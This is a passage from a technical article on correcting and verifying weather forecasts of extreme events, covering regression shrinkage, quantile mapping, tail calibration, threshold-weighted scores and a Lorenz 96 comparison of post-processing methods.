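Quantile mapping leaves *x* unchanged here, because forecasts and observations have the same distribution in standard units. On days with an observation of *y*, its forecasts average *ry*. For *y* = 3, that is 2.7 units at *r* = 0.9 and 1.5 units at *r* = 0.5. These forecasts are closer to the event than those from regression, but their mean squared error over all days is larger, at 2(1 − *r*), the same as for EVMOS, compared with 1 − *r*² for regression.

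| Correlation | Average forecast on days that reached 3 units, regression | Same, quantile mapping | Mean squared error, regression | Same, quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.43 | 2.70 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.47 | 2.10 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.40 |

Forecasting the long-term average every day gives an error of 1, so quantile mapping, like EVMOS, does worse than the long-term average when the correlation is below 0.5. For seasonal rainfall, Zhao and colleagues instead modelled the joint distribution of forecast and observation, which gave forecasts that were both unbiased and reliable.

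Quantile mapping can also seem to both under-correct and over-correct, depending on which days a forecaster examines. At *r* = 0.5, its forecasts average only 1.5 units on days that reach 3 units, which looks like under-correction, but on days when it forecasts 3 units, the weather averages only 1.5, which looks like over-correction.

### Choosing days by forecast or by outcome

At *r* = 0.5, regression falls 2.25 units short on days that reach 3 units, yet no other single-value correction has a smaller mean squared error over all days. The shortfall arises because these days were selected by their outcome. On all days with a corrected forecast of 1.5 units, the observations average 1.5, with some near zero and a few near 3. Keeping only the days that reached 3 units discards the lower outcomes, which makes the forecast look far too low.

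Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that this holds without a normal distribution, for any forecast that equals the true average of the possible outcomes. If a forecaster keeps only the cases whose outcomes exceed a threshold, those outcomes average more than the forecast, as long as outcomes on both sides of the threshold were possible. Raising the threshold removes the lowest remaining outcomes, so the forecast's shortfall stays the same or grows.

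In the normal case the shortfall is (1 − *r*²)*y*. At *r* = 0.9, it is 0.38 units for a 2-unit event and 0.76 for a 4-unit event. A shortfall that grows with the event's severity is therefore not enough to show that a method breaks down on extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the proof holds for fixed forecast information. The shortfall need not grow steadily in real samples, which mix places, dates and weather situations.

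Hydrologists call the average error on days with the same forecast Type I conditional bias, and the average error on days with the same outcome Type II. Seo, Shen and Lee (2022), in *Adaptive Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter*, note that calibration can correct Type I bias but not Type II. To find out whether a correction is too low, forecasters should therefore group the days by corrected forecast. If days with a corrected forecast of 36 °C average 38 °C, the correction needs changing. If they average 36 °C, the correction is right on average at that level, even though the forecast was too low on the days that reached 38 °C.

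The same effect can make a single model run look better than the average of an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's single high-resolution run with its ensemble mean on record-breaking heat in 2022. The single run was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. Averaging the members moves a forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes, much as regression does, while a single run keeps its full variability. Wessel and colleagues therefore do not take the single run's smaller error on records as evidence of a better forecast. Judging forecasts only on the days that became extreme favours exaggeration, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

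### Stretching the forecasts back out

By 1959, Klein and his colleagues had noticed this shrinkage: their regressions forecast extremes less often than they occurred. They suggested "inflation", which means multiplying the regression forecasts until they vary as much as the observations. In standard units, this turns *rx* back into *x*, so inflation is the same as quantile mapping when there is one predictor and the distributions are normal.

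Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, objects that inflation assumes the predictor determines all local variability. Two days with almost the same large-scale weather can have very different rain, and no multiplier can represent that difference. He recommends adding random noise with the missing variance instead. This suits a long simulated series, such as input to a landslide model, but not a single forecast, because the noise raises the mean squared error to 2(1 − *r*²), or 1.5 at *r* = 0.5. However, a large set of such noisy values for one day reproduces the regression's full probability distribution.

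Maraun (2014), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"*, tested how well these forecasts predict whether an observation will exceed its 95th percentile. He simulated 100,000 pairs of predictor and observation at each of three correlations. The regression mean and the inflated value each gave a yes-or-no forecast, while the full regression distribution gave a probability. The table shows the Brier skill scores.

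| Correlation | Regression mean, yes or no | Inflated value, yes or no | Regression probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation catches more of the extremes but causes so many false alarms that the score falls. The probability forecast scores best at every correlation and is the only one of the three that still has any skill at correlations of 0.7 and 0.5. Maraun concludes that inflation is unsuitable for predicting or simulating the weather.

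*Comment on "Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling"* (2016) disputes the part about prediction. It agrees that probabilities would be excellent, but argues that many users will not accept them and need a single value, and that inflation is one workable way to forecast rare events more often. This is a fair point about users, and someone who loses far more from a missed event than from a false alarm may well prefer an inflated forecast. But forecasters can also take a single value from the probability distribution, such as the value that the weather has only a 10% chance of exceeding. At *r* = 0.5, this value is 2.6 units for a raw forecast of 3 units. It is 1.1 units for an average forecast, so users must know that it is deliberately high.

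Stretching can also make extreme rain too widespread. *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (Maraun, 2013) shows that mapping daily rain from a model grid to much finer observations causes problems similar to those of inflation. If ten gauges lie in one grid box, they share one predictor, so the mapping gives all of them their heavy rain on the same day, even though a real cloudburst may hit only two.

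Between regression and full inflation there is a compromise that adds a penalty for Type II bias to the squared error. If the penalty has a weight of α, the best multiplier in the normal case is

*r*(1 + α) / (1 + α*r*²)

A weight of zero gives ordinary regression, and a weight of 1/*r* gives quantile mapping. The table shows the results at *r* = 0.5.

| Weight α | Multiplier | Average forecast on days that reached 3 units | Mean squared error |
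|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The correction in the last row removes the Type II bias completely, but its error is three times that of climatology. It has to double every forecast, including those for days that turn out ordinary, so that the forecasts before 3-unit events average 3 units.

*Improving Medium-range Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecast for Heavy-to-extreme Events* (2019) applies the penalty to rain forecasts because corrected forecasts commonly give heavy rain too low a probability. In tests on four-day rainfall totals for 18 river basins in the California-Nevada forecast centre's area, the penalised regression consistently beat a research version of the US weather service's method, most clearly for heavy and extreme rain. Zhang, Ghazvinian and Seo (2022), in *An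 enhanced meteorological ensemble postprocessing scheme*, report better calibration and less Type II bias in parts of three Californian basins.

If rain followed the normal model, the penalty could not have improved calibration, because ordinary regression would already give the right probabilities. The better calibration suggests that the original method had a fault in heavy rain. The relation may have been curved, or the errors may have grown with the amount of rain. The 2019 study notes that the penalised version can represent uneven errors more flexibly.

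Seo and colleagues use the same kind of penalty when they update a river model with new streamflow measurements. The penalty greatly improved flood predictions at 14 US locations. But they tested only periods of high flow and the five days on either side, so their results would hardly show any loss of accuracy on ordinary days.

### What the probabilities keep

The regression forecast *rx* is only the centre of a distribution with variance 1 − *r*², and most of the information about extremes is in the rest of that distribution. Suppose the raw forecast and the warning threshold are both 3 units.

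- At *r* = 0.9, the centre is 2.7 and the standard deviation 0.44. The threshold is 0.69 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is about 25%.
- At *r* = 0.5, the centre is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87. The threshold is 1.73 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance is about 4%.

Without a forecast, the chance is 0.13%, so even the weaker forecast raises it about 30-fold. In the temperature example, a corrected value of 32 °C would not cause alarm, but a 4% chance of passing 38 °C may justify opening a cooling centre. The corrected value itself would almost never trigger a warning, because at *r* = 0.5 it exceeds 3 units only if the raw forecast exceeds 6, which happens about once in a billion days.

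Correct probabilities can look low after an extreme event. On days when the weather passes 3 units, the forecast probability of that event averages about 29% at *r* = 0.9 and only 1.2% at *r* = 0.5. With the weaker signal, most 3-unit events follow an unremarkable forecast, and a forecaster who gave a high probability after every unremarkable forecast would be wrong nearly every time. Over the whole record, the correct probabilities still add up to the expected number of events.

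*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* mentions a suggestion by Pantillon and colleagues (2018) that post-processing can make forecasts of extremes worse through regression to the mean. This shrinkage is unavoidable in single-value forecasts, but for probability forecasts, Williams (2016), in *Statistical methods for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, found that post-processing helped more with extreme events than with common ones. He compared several methods, including EMOS and Bayesian model averaging, for events with frequencies of 50%, 2% and 1%. However, he used a simplified chaotic system, and even his rarest event was about seven times as common as a 3-unit event.

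### A rare process that the predictors miss

The accuracy of forecast probabilities depends on the spread and shape of the distribution behind them. Suppose a forecaster has corrected the wind forecasts at a station, and the remaining errors (observation minus forecast) nearly always follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. But in 1 case in 200, a process that can't be detected from the predictors adds 12 m/s to the observed wind. A real example is a sting jet, a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends in some winter storms.

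Maximum likelihood fits one normal distribution to all of these errors. Its mean is 12/200 = 0.06 m/s. Its variance is 2.25 from the ordinary errors plus 0.72 from the rare process, so its standard deviation is 1.72 m/s. The table compares the fitted distribution with the true one.

| Error above | True chance | Chance from the fitted normal | Fitted divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 9.6% | 13.0% | 1.4 |
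| 3 m/s | 2.8% | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 5 m/s | 0.54% | 0.21% | 0.4 |
| 10 m/s | 0.45% | 4 in a billion | about 1 in a million |

The same fit overestimates the probability of moderate errors, up to about 4.3 m/s, and underestimates the probability of larger ones. The rare cases widen the whole distribution, which makes moderate errors seem too likely. But a normal curve falls so fast that no reasonable widening gives enough probability to the second group of errors, around 12 m/s. A forecaster who tests the correction only at 3 m/s would reduce the spread, which would make the forecast of the dangerous cases even worse.

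A short training window also makes the fit unstable. A 40-day window has an 82% chance of containing none of the rare cases. The fitted standard deviation is then about 1.5 m/s, and the fitted distribution gives errors above 3 m/s a probability of 2.3%, which is slightly too low. If the window contains one rare case, the standard deviation rises to about 2.4 m/s and the probability to 13%, nearly five times the true value. Both stay high until the case drops out of the window 40 days later. Even during those weeks, the probability given to an error above 10 m/s is only 0.003%.

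These failures are real, because they remain when forecasters group the cases by forecast probability. Wang and colleagues found an example when they applied EMOS to forecasts of record heat in 2022 from WeatherNext 2, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, at lead times of one to seven days. In cases where the corrected probability of a record was between 6% and 10%, with an average of 8.0%, records followed only 2.4% of the time. The forecast-to-observed ratio rose from 1.3 at the 99th percentile to 2.0 at the old record and 6.7 at one standard deviation above it.

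Here a normal distribution gave the far tail too much probability, the opposite of the wind example. Wessel and colleagues also found that EMOS over-forecast heat records when applied to ECMWF's ensemble, and they suggest that the normal distribution has too heavy a tail for such temperatures. Wang and colleagues do not settle on one cause, since the corrected centre, the spread and the shape of the tail could all contribute. For example, if errors are smaller on very hot days than on other days with the same ensemble spread, a distribution fitted to all days will be too wide on the hot ones.

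A distribution that allows for the rare process, or one with a heavier or bounded tail, can bring the total probability closer to the observed frequency than a normal distribution does. In the wind example, the best such distribution would give an error above 10 m/s a 0.45% chance. But without a predictor for the process, it would give the same chance every day.

### A bias that changes on the hottest days

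The centre of the distribution can also be wrong on extreme days, even if it is right on average. Suppose a model is 2 °C too cold on 98% of days and has no bias on the 2% of days with the hottest forecasts. On average, it is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 °C too cold. Adding 1.96 °C to every forecast removes almost all of the bias on ordinary days but makes the hottest forecasts almost 2 °C too warm.

If a model is 2 °C too cold on 98% of days and 6 °C too cold on the hottest 2%, its average error is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 6 = 2.08 °C. The larger error on the hottest days could arise because the model keeps the soil too moist in a drought. Adding 2.08 °C to every forecast leaves those days 3.92 °C too cold.

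| Model's bias on the hottest 2% | Correction added | Hottest days after correction | Squared bias averaged over all days, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 °C | 1.96 °C too warm | 3.92 and 0.08 |
| 6 °C too cold | 2.08 °C | 3.92 °C too cold | 4.64 and 0.31 |

In both cases the averaged squared bias falls by more than 90%, so a score over all days would make the correction look very successful. In the first case, though, the correction created an error on the days that matter most. A regression slope may help a little, but the other 98% of days still largely determine the fitted line.

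Unlike the hidden process, this problem has a remedy, because forecasters can tell from the forecast itself which days need a different correction. They can make the correction nonlinear or fit it separately for each weather situation. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) describes a heatwave warning service whose district forecasts of heatwave severity had almost no bias on the first day, but were biased two days later when the forecast severity was positive. The size of the bias varied between districts. The remedy was isotonic regression, which lets the correction vary freely with the forecast as long as a higher forecast never gives a lower corrected value. Williams similarly found that a flexible correction of the ensemble's centre improved forecasts of extremes in his simplified system.

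There are few hot days for fitting the bend. The hottest 2% of a 92-day summer is about two days, so five summers provide about nine. If the errors on those days have a standard deviation of 2 °C, their average is uncertain by about 0.7 °C, and by more if the nine days come from only two or three heatwaves. Nine days may be enough to detect a 4 °C difference from the usual bias, but they are barely enough to detect a 2 °C difference.

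If a forecaster selects the hottest 2% of days by observed temperature, even perfectly corrected forecasts will look too cold on those days. Part of an apparent 4 °C error would then come from the selection, so raising the correction by the full 4 °C would make forecasts of extreme heat too warm. Grouping the days by forecast temperature, soil moisture or any other predictor avoids this.

### Signal that is missing from the predictors

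Any correction method, whether a regression, a quantile mapping or a neural network, must treat two days with identical predictors the same way. A more flexible method can help only by using differences in the predictors that a linear fit misses.

Recalibrating the probabilities does not help to distinguish days that break a record from days that don't. Wang and colleagues applied an isotonic correction, refitted to recent cases, to the record probabilities from WeatherNext 2 and EMOS. The forecast-to-observed ratio fell from 1.97 to 0.97 and the Brier score improved by about 11%. But a single isotonic correction for all places can only keep the probabilities in the same order or make some of them equal. If a day that stayed below the record had a higher probability than a day that broke it, the correction cannot reverse their order. Wang and colleagues note that improving the ranking can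 require new predictors, a different weather model or a correction that changes the order.

In the wind example, even a modest new predictor would make a difference. Suppose a certain pressure pattern occurs on 10% of days and makes the hidden process four times as likely as usual. The chance of an error above 10 m/s would then be 1.8% on those days and 0.3% on the others, instead of 0.45% on all of them. With a predictor that identified the process every time, the chance would be 91% on days when the process occurred and practically zero on the rest.

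## How to judge a correction on rare events

Suppose that the temperature at a station exceeds 38 °C on 10 days out of 1,000. A careful forecaster gives this a 4% chance on 200 of the days, and it happens on 8 of them. On the other 800 days, the forecaster gives it a 0.25% chance, and it happens on 2. Both probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. An alarmist forecasts a 100% chance every day. On the 10 hot days alone, the careful forecaster's average Brier score is 0.94 and the alarmist's is 0, which is perfect. Over all 1,000 days, the careful forecaster scores 0.0097 and the alarmist scores 0.99.

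### Why the extreme days alone mislead

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that full distributions have the same problem. They simulated outcomes in standard units and compared the best possible forecast with a copy shifted upwards by 2.5 units. The average CRPS over all cases was 0.46 for the best forecast and 2.05 for the shifted one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 0.96 for the best forecast and 0.79 for the shifted one, which therefore appeared better.

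A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the probabilities they believe. The Brier score and the CRPS are both proper, but they lose this property when a reviewer drops the days without an extreme. The best strategy is then to forecast an extreme with certainty every day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive, in which forecasters get credit for predicting extremes that occur and nobody checks their false alarms.

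The dilemma is worst when the precursor signal is weak. In the simulation, the best forecast had a correlation of only about 0.58 with the outcome. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the best forecast also scored best on the extreme cases.

Scoring only the cases where a record occurred can make post-processed forecasts look better than they are. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted how often a heat record lay above every ensemble member. This happened for 9 to 16% of records with the EMOS-corrected ECMWF ensemble and 9 to 17% with the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, so the two look equally good. But EMOS forecast records too often, which a count of missed records doesn't show. Over all cases, EMOS's Brier score for records three days ahead was 14% better than the raw ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better.

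### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every day but counts only the part of the forecast above a threshold *t*:

twCRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*, from *z* = *t* to infinity

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value at or below *z*, *y* is the observation, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. The score remains proper because the threshold does not depend on the outcome.

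It equals the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing every value below the threshold, forecast or observed, with the threshold itself. With a threshold of 32 °C, for example, the earlier ensemble of 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 °C becomes 32, 32, 32, 32 and 33 °C.

- **A hit.** The temperature reaches 34 °C. The gap is 0.8 between 32 and 33 °C and 1 between 33 and 34 °C, so the score is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 °C.
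- **A false alarm.** The temperature reaches only 30 °C, which clipping raises to 32 °C. The gap is 0.2 between 32 and 33 °C, so the score is 0.04 °C. Any other observation up to 32 °C would give the same score.

An exaggerated ensemble, 3 °C warmer throughout, does better on the hit and worse on the false alarm.

| Ensemble | 34 °C observed | 30 °C observed | Average if 1 day in 5 reaches 34 °C |
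|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.64 °C | 0.04 °C | 0.36 °C |
| 3 °C warmer | 0.40 °C | 1.20 °C | 1.04 °C |

If these are the only two outcomes, the warmer ensemble wins only if more than about 48% of such days reach 34 °C.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* compares this score with an outcome-weighted version, which discards the part of the forecast below the threshold and rescales the rest. The outcome-weighted score is zero whenever the observed value does not pass the threshold. It ignores the forecast probability of passing the threshold and measures only how well the forecast predicts severity, so judging the probability requires a second score.

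The threshold-weighted CRPS scores only the part of the forecast above the threshold, so it can only stay the same or fall as the threshold rises. A lower value at 40 °C than at 35 °C therefore does not mean the forecasts are better. Comparisons have to use the same threshold, and the ordinary CRPS is still necessary because errors wholly below the threshold do not affect the weighted score.

The threshold can also be too high for the data. If no day in the test period exceeds 40 °C, the score above 40 °C depends only on the probabilities forecast for that range, and the forecast with the lowest probability scores best, whether or not that probability is accurate. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, their tests increasingly favoured a normal distribution over a better forecast with a heavier tail.

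### Calibration in the tail

Even with plenty of data, a forecast with the wrong tail can get a good average score. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. They also show that combining several scores does not solve the problem, so they check the tail directly, in two parts.

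The first test is whether the corrected forecasts predict threshold crossings as often as they occur. The forecast-to-observed ratio is the sum of the forecast probabilities divided by the number of observed events. If the daily probabilities of exceeding 38 °C add up to 15 but only 10 days exceed it, the ratio is 1.5, and the event is over-forecast.

The second part is how far the outcomes go beyond the threshold. For each day that crosses it, calculate where the observation falls within the forecast tail:

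rank = [*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

Suppose the forecast gave a 10% chance of exceeding 38 °C and a 4% chance of exceeding 39.5 °C, and the day reached 39.5 °C. The rank is (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6. Over many days above 38 °C, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean the forecast tail is too short, and too many near 0 mean it is too long. This check selects days by their outcome, but it also restricts the forecast to temperatures above 38 °C, so a correct forecast still passes.

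Both parts are necessary. Halving the two probabilities to 5% and 2% leaves the rank at 0.6 but halves the ratio. Conversely, a forecast can give the right chance of passing 38 °C but no chance of passing 39 °C, in a place where hot days often reach 41 °C.

Overall calibration does not guarantee either part. The usual check finds where each day's observation ranks in the forecast distribution, then counts the days that fall in each of, say, ten equal bins. With 1,000 independent days, each bin should hold about 100, give or take 9 or 10. Five gales to which the forecast gave almost no probability would add only five days to the top bin, too few to notice.

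Allen and colleagues compared two corrections of ECMWF's one-day-ahead ensemble rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Both used EMOS, one with a logistic distribution and the other with a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, each censored at zero. Both were much more reliable overall than the raw ensemble. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so a forecaster who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen it. But its tail was far too light above 10 and 15 mm, roughly the top 1% and 0.5% of observations.

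The GEV version was much better in the tail, though not flawless. Three of its six statistical tests, at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, gave p-values below 0.05. However, the tests treated all 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation as independent, which makes low p-values more likely than they should be.

Published ratios need care because they are defined in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast by observed. Allen and colleagues and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues divide observed by forecast. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), who also use these diagnostics in training, do the same in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. The 0.72 that Wessel, Spuler and colleagues report for EMOS on heat records is therefore 1/0.72, or 1.39, as a forecast-to-observed ratio. Their 1.48 for the raw ensemble becomes 0.68,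 which is under-forecasting.

Errors that cancel may also produce a ratio near 1. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network called STAC, with extra weight on the tail, to correct forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather. The corrected forecasts had a ratio of 1.07 for heat records over all land, one to seven days ahead. But in the 20% of grid cells where the old record was closest to the 99th percentile, relative to local variability, the ratio at seven days was 1.71. Calculating the ratio separately for regions, seasons and ranges of forecast probability helps find such errors.

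### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score for passing a threshold can be split by outcome. If *p* is the forecast probability and *n* the number of all cases, then

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(1 − *p*)² over exceedances + (1/*n*) Σ*p*² over non-exceedances

The first sum is the penalty for giving too little probability to events that happened, and the second is the penalty for giving probability to events that did not. Both use the full *n*, so they add up to the ordinary score. The table shows both penalties, totalled over 1,000 days, for the station with 10 hot days. It also includes a forecaster who triples the careful forecaster's probabilities and one who gives the long-term frequency every day.

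| Forecast | Penalty on the 10 hot days | Penalty on the other 990 | Total | Forecast-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 4% or 0.25% | 9.4 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 1 |
| Tripled: 12% or 0.75% | 8.2 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 3 |
| 1% every day | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 100% every day | 0 | 990 | 990 | 100 |

Tripling the probabilities improves the score on the hot days but worsens it on the other days. Neither part is a fair score by itself, because a forecaster can always improve the first by raising every probability and the second by lowering them. The split is useful for finding where a difference in the total score comes from.

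Wang and colleagues compared STAC with EMOS applied to WeatherNext 2. Per 10,000 cases, the total penalty for forecasts of heat records was 21.2 with STAC and 23.8 with EMOS. STAC had the larger penalty on days that broke a record, 16.1 against 12.2, but a much smaller one on days that did not, 5.1 against 11.5. Its lower total came from fewer false alarms rather than from giving more probability to the records that occurred. Comparing the two as warning systems would also require a rule for when to warn and an estimate of the harm done by missed records and by false alarms.

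### Telling extreme days from ordinary ones

Discrimination is a forecast's ability to give higher probabilities to days that become extreme than to days that do not. One measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. Suppose a service warns whenever the probability exceeds some level. If it lowers that level, it catches more extreme days but also warns on more ordinary ones. The curve plots the share of extreme days with a warning against the share of ordinary days with a warning as the level changes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen extreme day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen ordinary day, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a forecast that never changes.

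The careful forecaster and the forecaster who triples the probabilities have the same AUC, 0.80, because tripling doesn't change the order of the days. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every probability never changes the AUC. A correction can change it by rescaling the probabilities differently at each place, if the places are pooled, or by creating ties between probabilities that were unequal.

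Eight to ten days ahead, STAC forecast 1.09 times as many heat records as occurred, while EMOS applied to WeatherNext 2 forecast 2.73 times as many. But EMOS was better at ranking cases by their chance of a record, with an AUC of 0.965 compared with 0.889 for STAC. The fault in EMOS is easier to fix, because rescaling can lower its probabilities without losing that better ranking, whereas it would not improve STAC's ranking.

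A forecast with an AUC close to 1 can still rank many ordinary cases above a rare event. Every forecast that Wang and colleagues tested at one to seven days ahead had an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.99 for records, which occurred in about 3 cases per 1,000. With an AUC of 0.98, about 20 ordinary cases per 1,000 rank above a record on average.

### How much a few events can prove

Suppose again that the forecast probabilities add up to 15 events and only 10 happen. If the events are independent and the forecast is right, 10 or fewer will still happen about 12% of the time, so a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of over-forecasting. The same ratio with 150 events forecast and 100 observed would be very unlikely to arise by chance. As with pooled training data, though, 100 events from 10 heatwaves are little better evidence than 10 events.

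Block bootstrapping allows for much of this clustering. Wang and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Divide the forecast start dates into blocks of seven days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is about as long as the original. Keep all places and lead times for a date together.
3. Calculate the scores of both corrections on this sample, and the difference between them.
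4. Repeat 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the uncertainty interval.

The data contained 654 cases more than one standard deviation above the old heat record. If these were independent, the number of events would be uncertain by about 8%. But a single hot day can affect many neighbouring grid cells, and can count up to seven times in each, once per lead time, so the bootstrap intervals are much wider. STAC's ratio was estimated at 0.91, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.77, and the ratio for EMOS applied to WeatherNext 2 was estimated at 6.7, with an interval of 4.0 to 14.9. The EMOS forecast clearly gave too much probability to such heat, but the data can't show whether STAC gave too much or too little.

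Bootstrapping only reuses weather from the test period, so resampling 2022 cannot show how a correction would have done in a summer with different heatwaves. Resampling in blocks also splits up any heatwave longer than a block, which can make the confidence interval too narrow.

Even for ordinary weather, scores from a small sample can rank forecasts wrongly. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 1,000 outcomes from a known Gumbel distribution. The CRPS ranked the true distribution third of five, behind two estimated from samples. With a million outcomes the ranking was as expected, though many of the differences were still not significant. They advise using several scores and giving a bootstrap interval for each.

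### A checklist

- **Fix the thresholds beforehand.** Take them from an earlier period, as Wang and colleagues did. Include at least one threshold low enough to give plenty of events.
- **Keep all cases.** If the data need sorting, sort them by forecast or by season and place.
- **Report four results together.** These are the overall CRPS, a tail score (the threshold-weighted CRPS or the Brier score), the forecast-to-observed ratio and the AUC. Give intervals, and say how many separate storms or heatwaves the events come from.
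- **Name the reference data.** With the same thresholds for 2022, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 5,129 heat records in the ERA5 reanalysis but 3,514 in the starting fields of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, and the choice of reference can also change which forecast ranks first.

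## Controlled tests and winter storms

In a simplified model of the atmosphere with plenty of data, post-processing improved forecasts of rare events more than forecasts of common ones. In ten winter storms over Germany, it improved some forecasts and made others worse. The first result is an average over millions of forecasts and the second concerns single storms, which explains only part of the difference.

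### A toy atmosphere

The Lorenz 1996 system is a small set of equations that behaves somewhat like the weather. Eight slow variables, arranged in a ring, stand for large-scale features such as the jet stream. Each has 32 fast partners, which stand for small-scale features such as local showers. Williams, Ferro and Kwasniok (2015), in *A comparison of ensemble post-processing methods for extreme events*, used this system to compare methods of post-processing, and Williams gives the full results in his thesis. Slow variable *j* changes at the rate

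d*X*ⱼ/d*t* = *X*ⱼ₋₁(*X*ⱼ₊₁ − *X*ⱼ₋₂) − *X*ⱼ + 20 − (sum of its 32 fast variables)

The forecast model leaves out the fast variables. It estimates their sum from *X*ⱼ with a fixed polynomial, much as a weather model uses a simplified formula for clouds. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Run the full system to produce the "true" weather.
2. Start 24 ensemble members from slightly wrong copies of the true state, and run the simplified model to five lead times.
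3. Fit each method to 100, 300 or 1,000 past cases, and repeat this with 500 separate training samples.
4. Test every fit on the same 190,000 independent cases.

The task was to forecast whether one slow variable would fall below a threshold, which happened 50%, 2% or 1% of the time, depending on the threshold. The test cases contain about 1,900 of the rarest events. A weather station would need about 520 years of daily data to record as many.

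The comparison covered EMOS, Bayesian model averaging, ensemble dressing and logistic regression. Like Bayesian model averaging, ensemble dressing puts a curve around each member, but it calculates the width of the curves directly from past errors instead of searching for the best fit.

The table gives Brier skill scores relative to the long-term frequency, calculated from Williams's Brier scores for fits to 1,000 cases. One version of EMOS shifts the ensemble mean by a constant, and the other also multiplies it by a slope coefficient.

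| Event frequency | Lead time | Raw ensemble | EMOS, shift only | EMOS, shift and slope | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

For the common event, post-processing raised skill by at most 0.03. For the 1% event, EMOS with a slope raised it by 0.07 at the shortest lead time and by 0.2 to 0.3 at the other two. At the longest lead time, the raw probabilities were no better than the long-term frequency, but the ensemble still contained a usable signal.

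The slope accounted for most of the improvement at the longer lead times. With the shift alone, EMOS gave the rare event too high a probability. The slope pulls unusually low forecasts back towards the average, which brought the probabilities much closer to the observed frequencies. The same pull weakens single-value forecasts of extremes, but here it corrected over-forecasting. At the shortest lead time, it overcorrected slightly, leaving the probabilities of the 1% event too low.

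Letting the fit also rescale the ensemble variance seldom helped. At the longest lead time, it lowered the skill of EMOS for the 1% event from 0.29 to 0.26. Williams suggests that when only a few members reach the threshold, a single normal curve has to become wider to give the event a realistic probability. Methods that put a curve around each member don't need the extra width.

When Bayesian model averaging, dressing and EMOS used the same shift and slope, they performed almost equally, with skill scores of 0.29, 0.28 and 0.29 for the 1% event at the longest lead time. Logistic regression came last and fell further behind with smaller training samples. A sample of 1,000 cases contains about ten of the 1% events, and a sample of 100 contains about one. Logistic regression does not use how close the other cases came to the threshold. The other three methods performed about the same whether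 they were fitted by likelihood or by CRPS.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes real extremes hard to correct. The toy climate has no seasons or trend, and the forecast model gets no upgrades. The observations are exact and describe the same quantity as the forecast, whereas a real rain gauge samples only one point in a grid box. The model also simulates the forecast variable directly, so its extremes come from the same equations as its ordinary values. The experiment has no process that appears once in several years and that the model may not represent.

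### Ten winter storms over Germany

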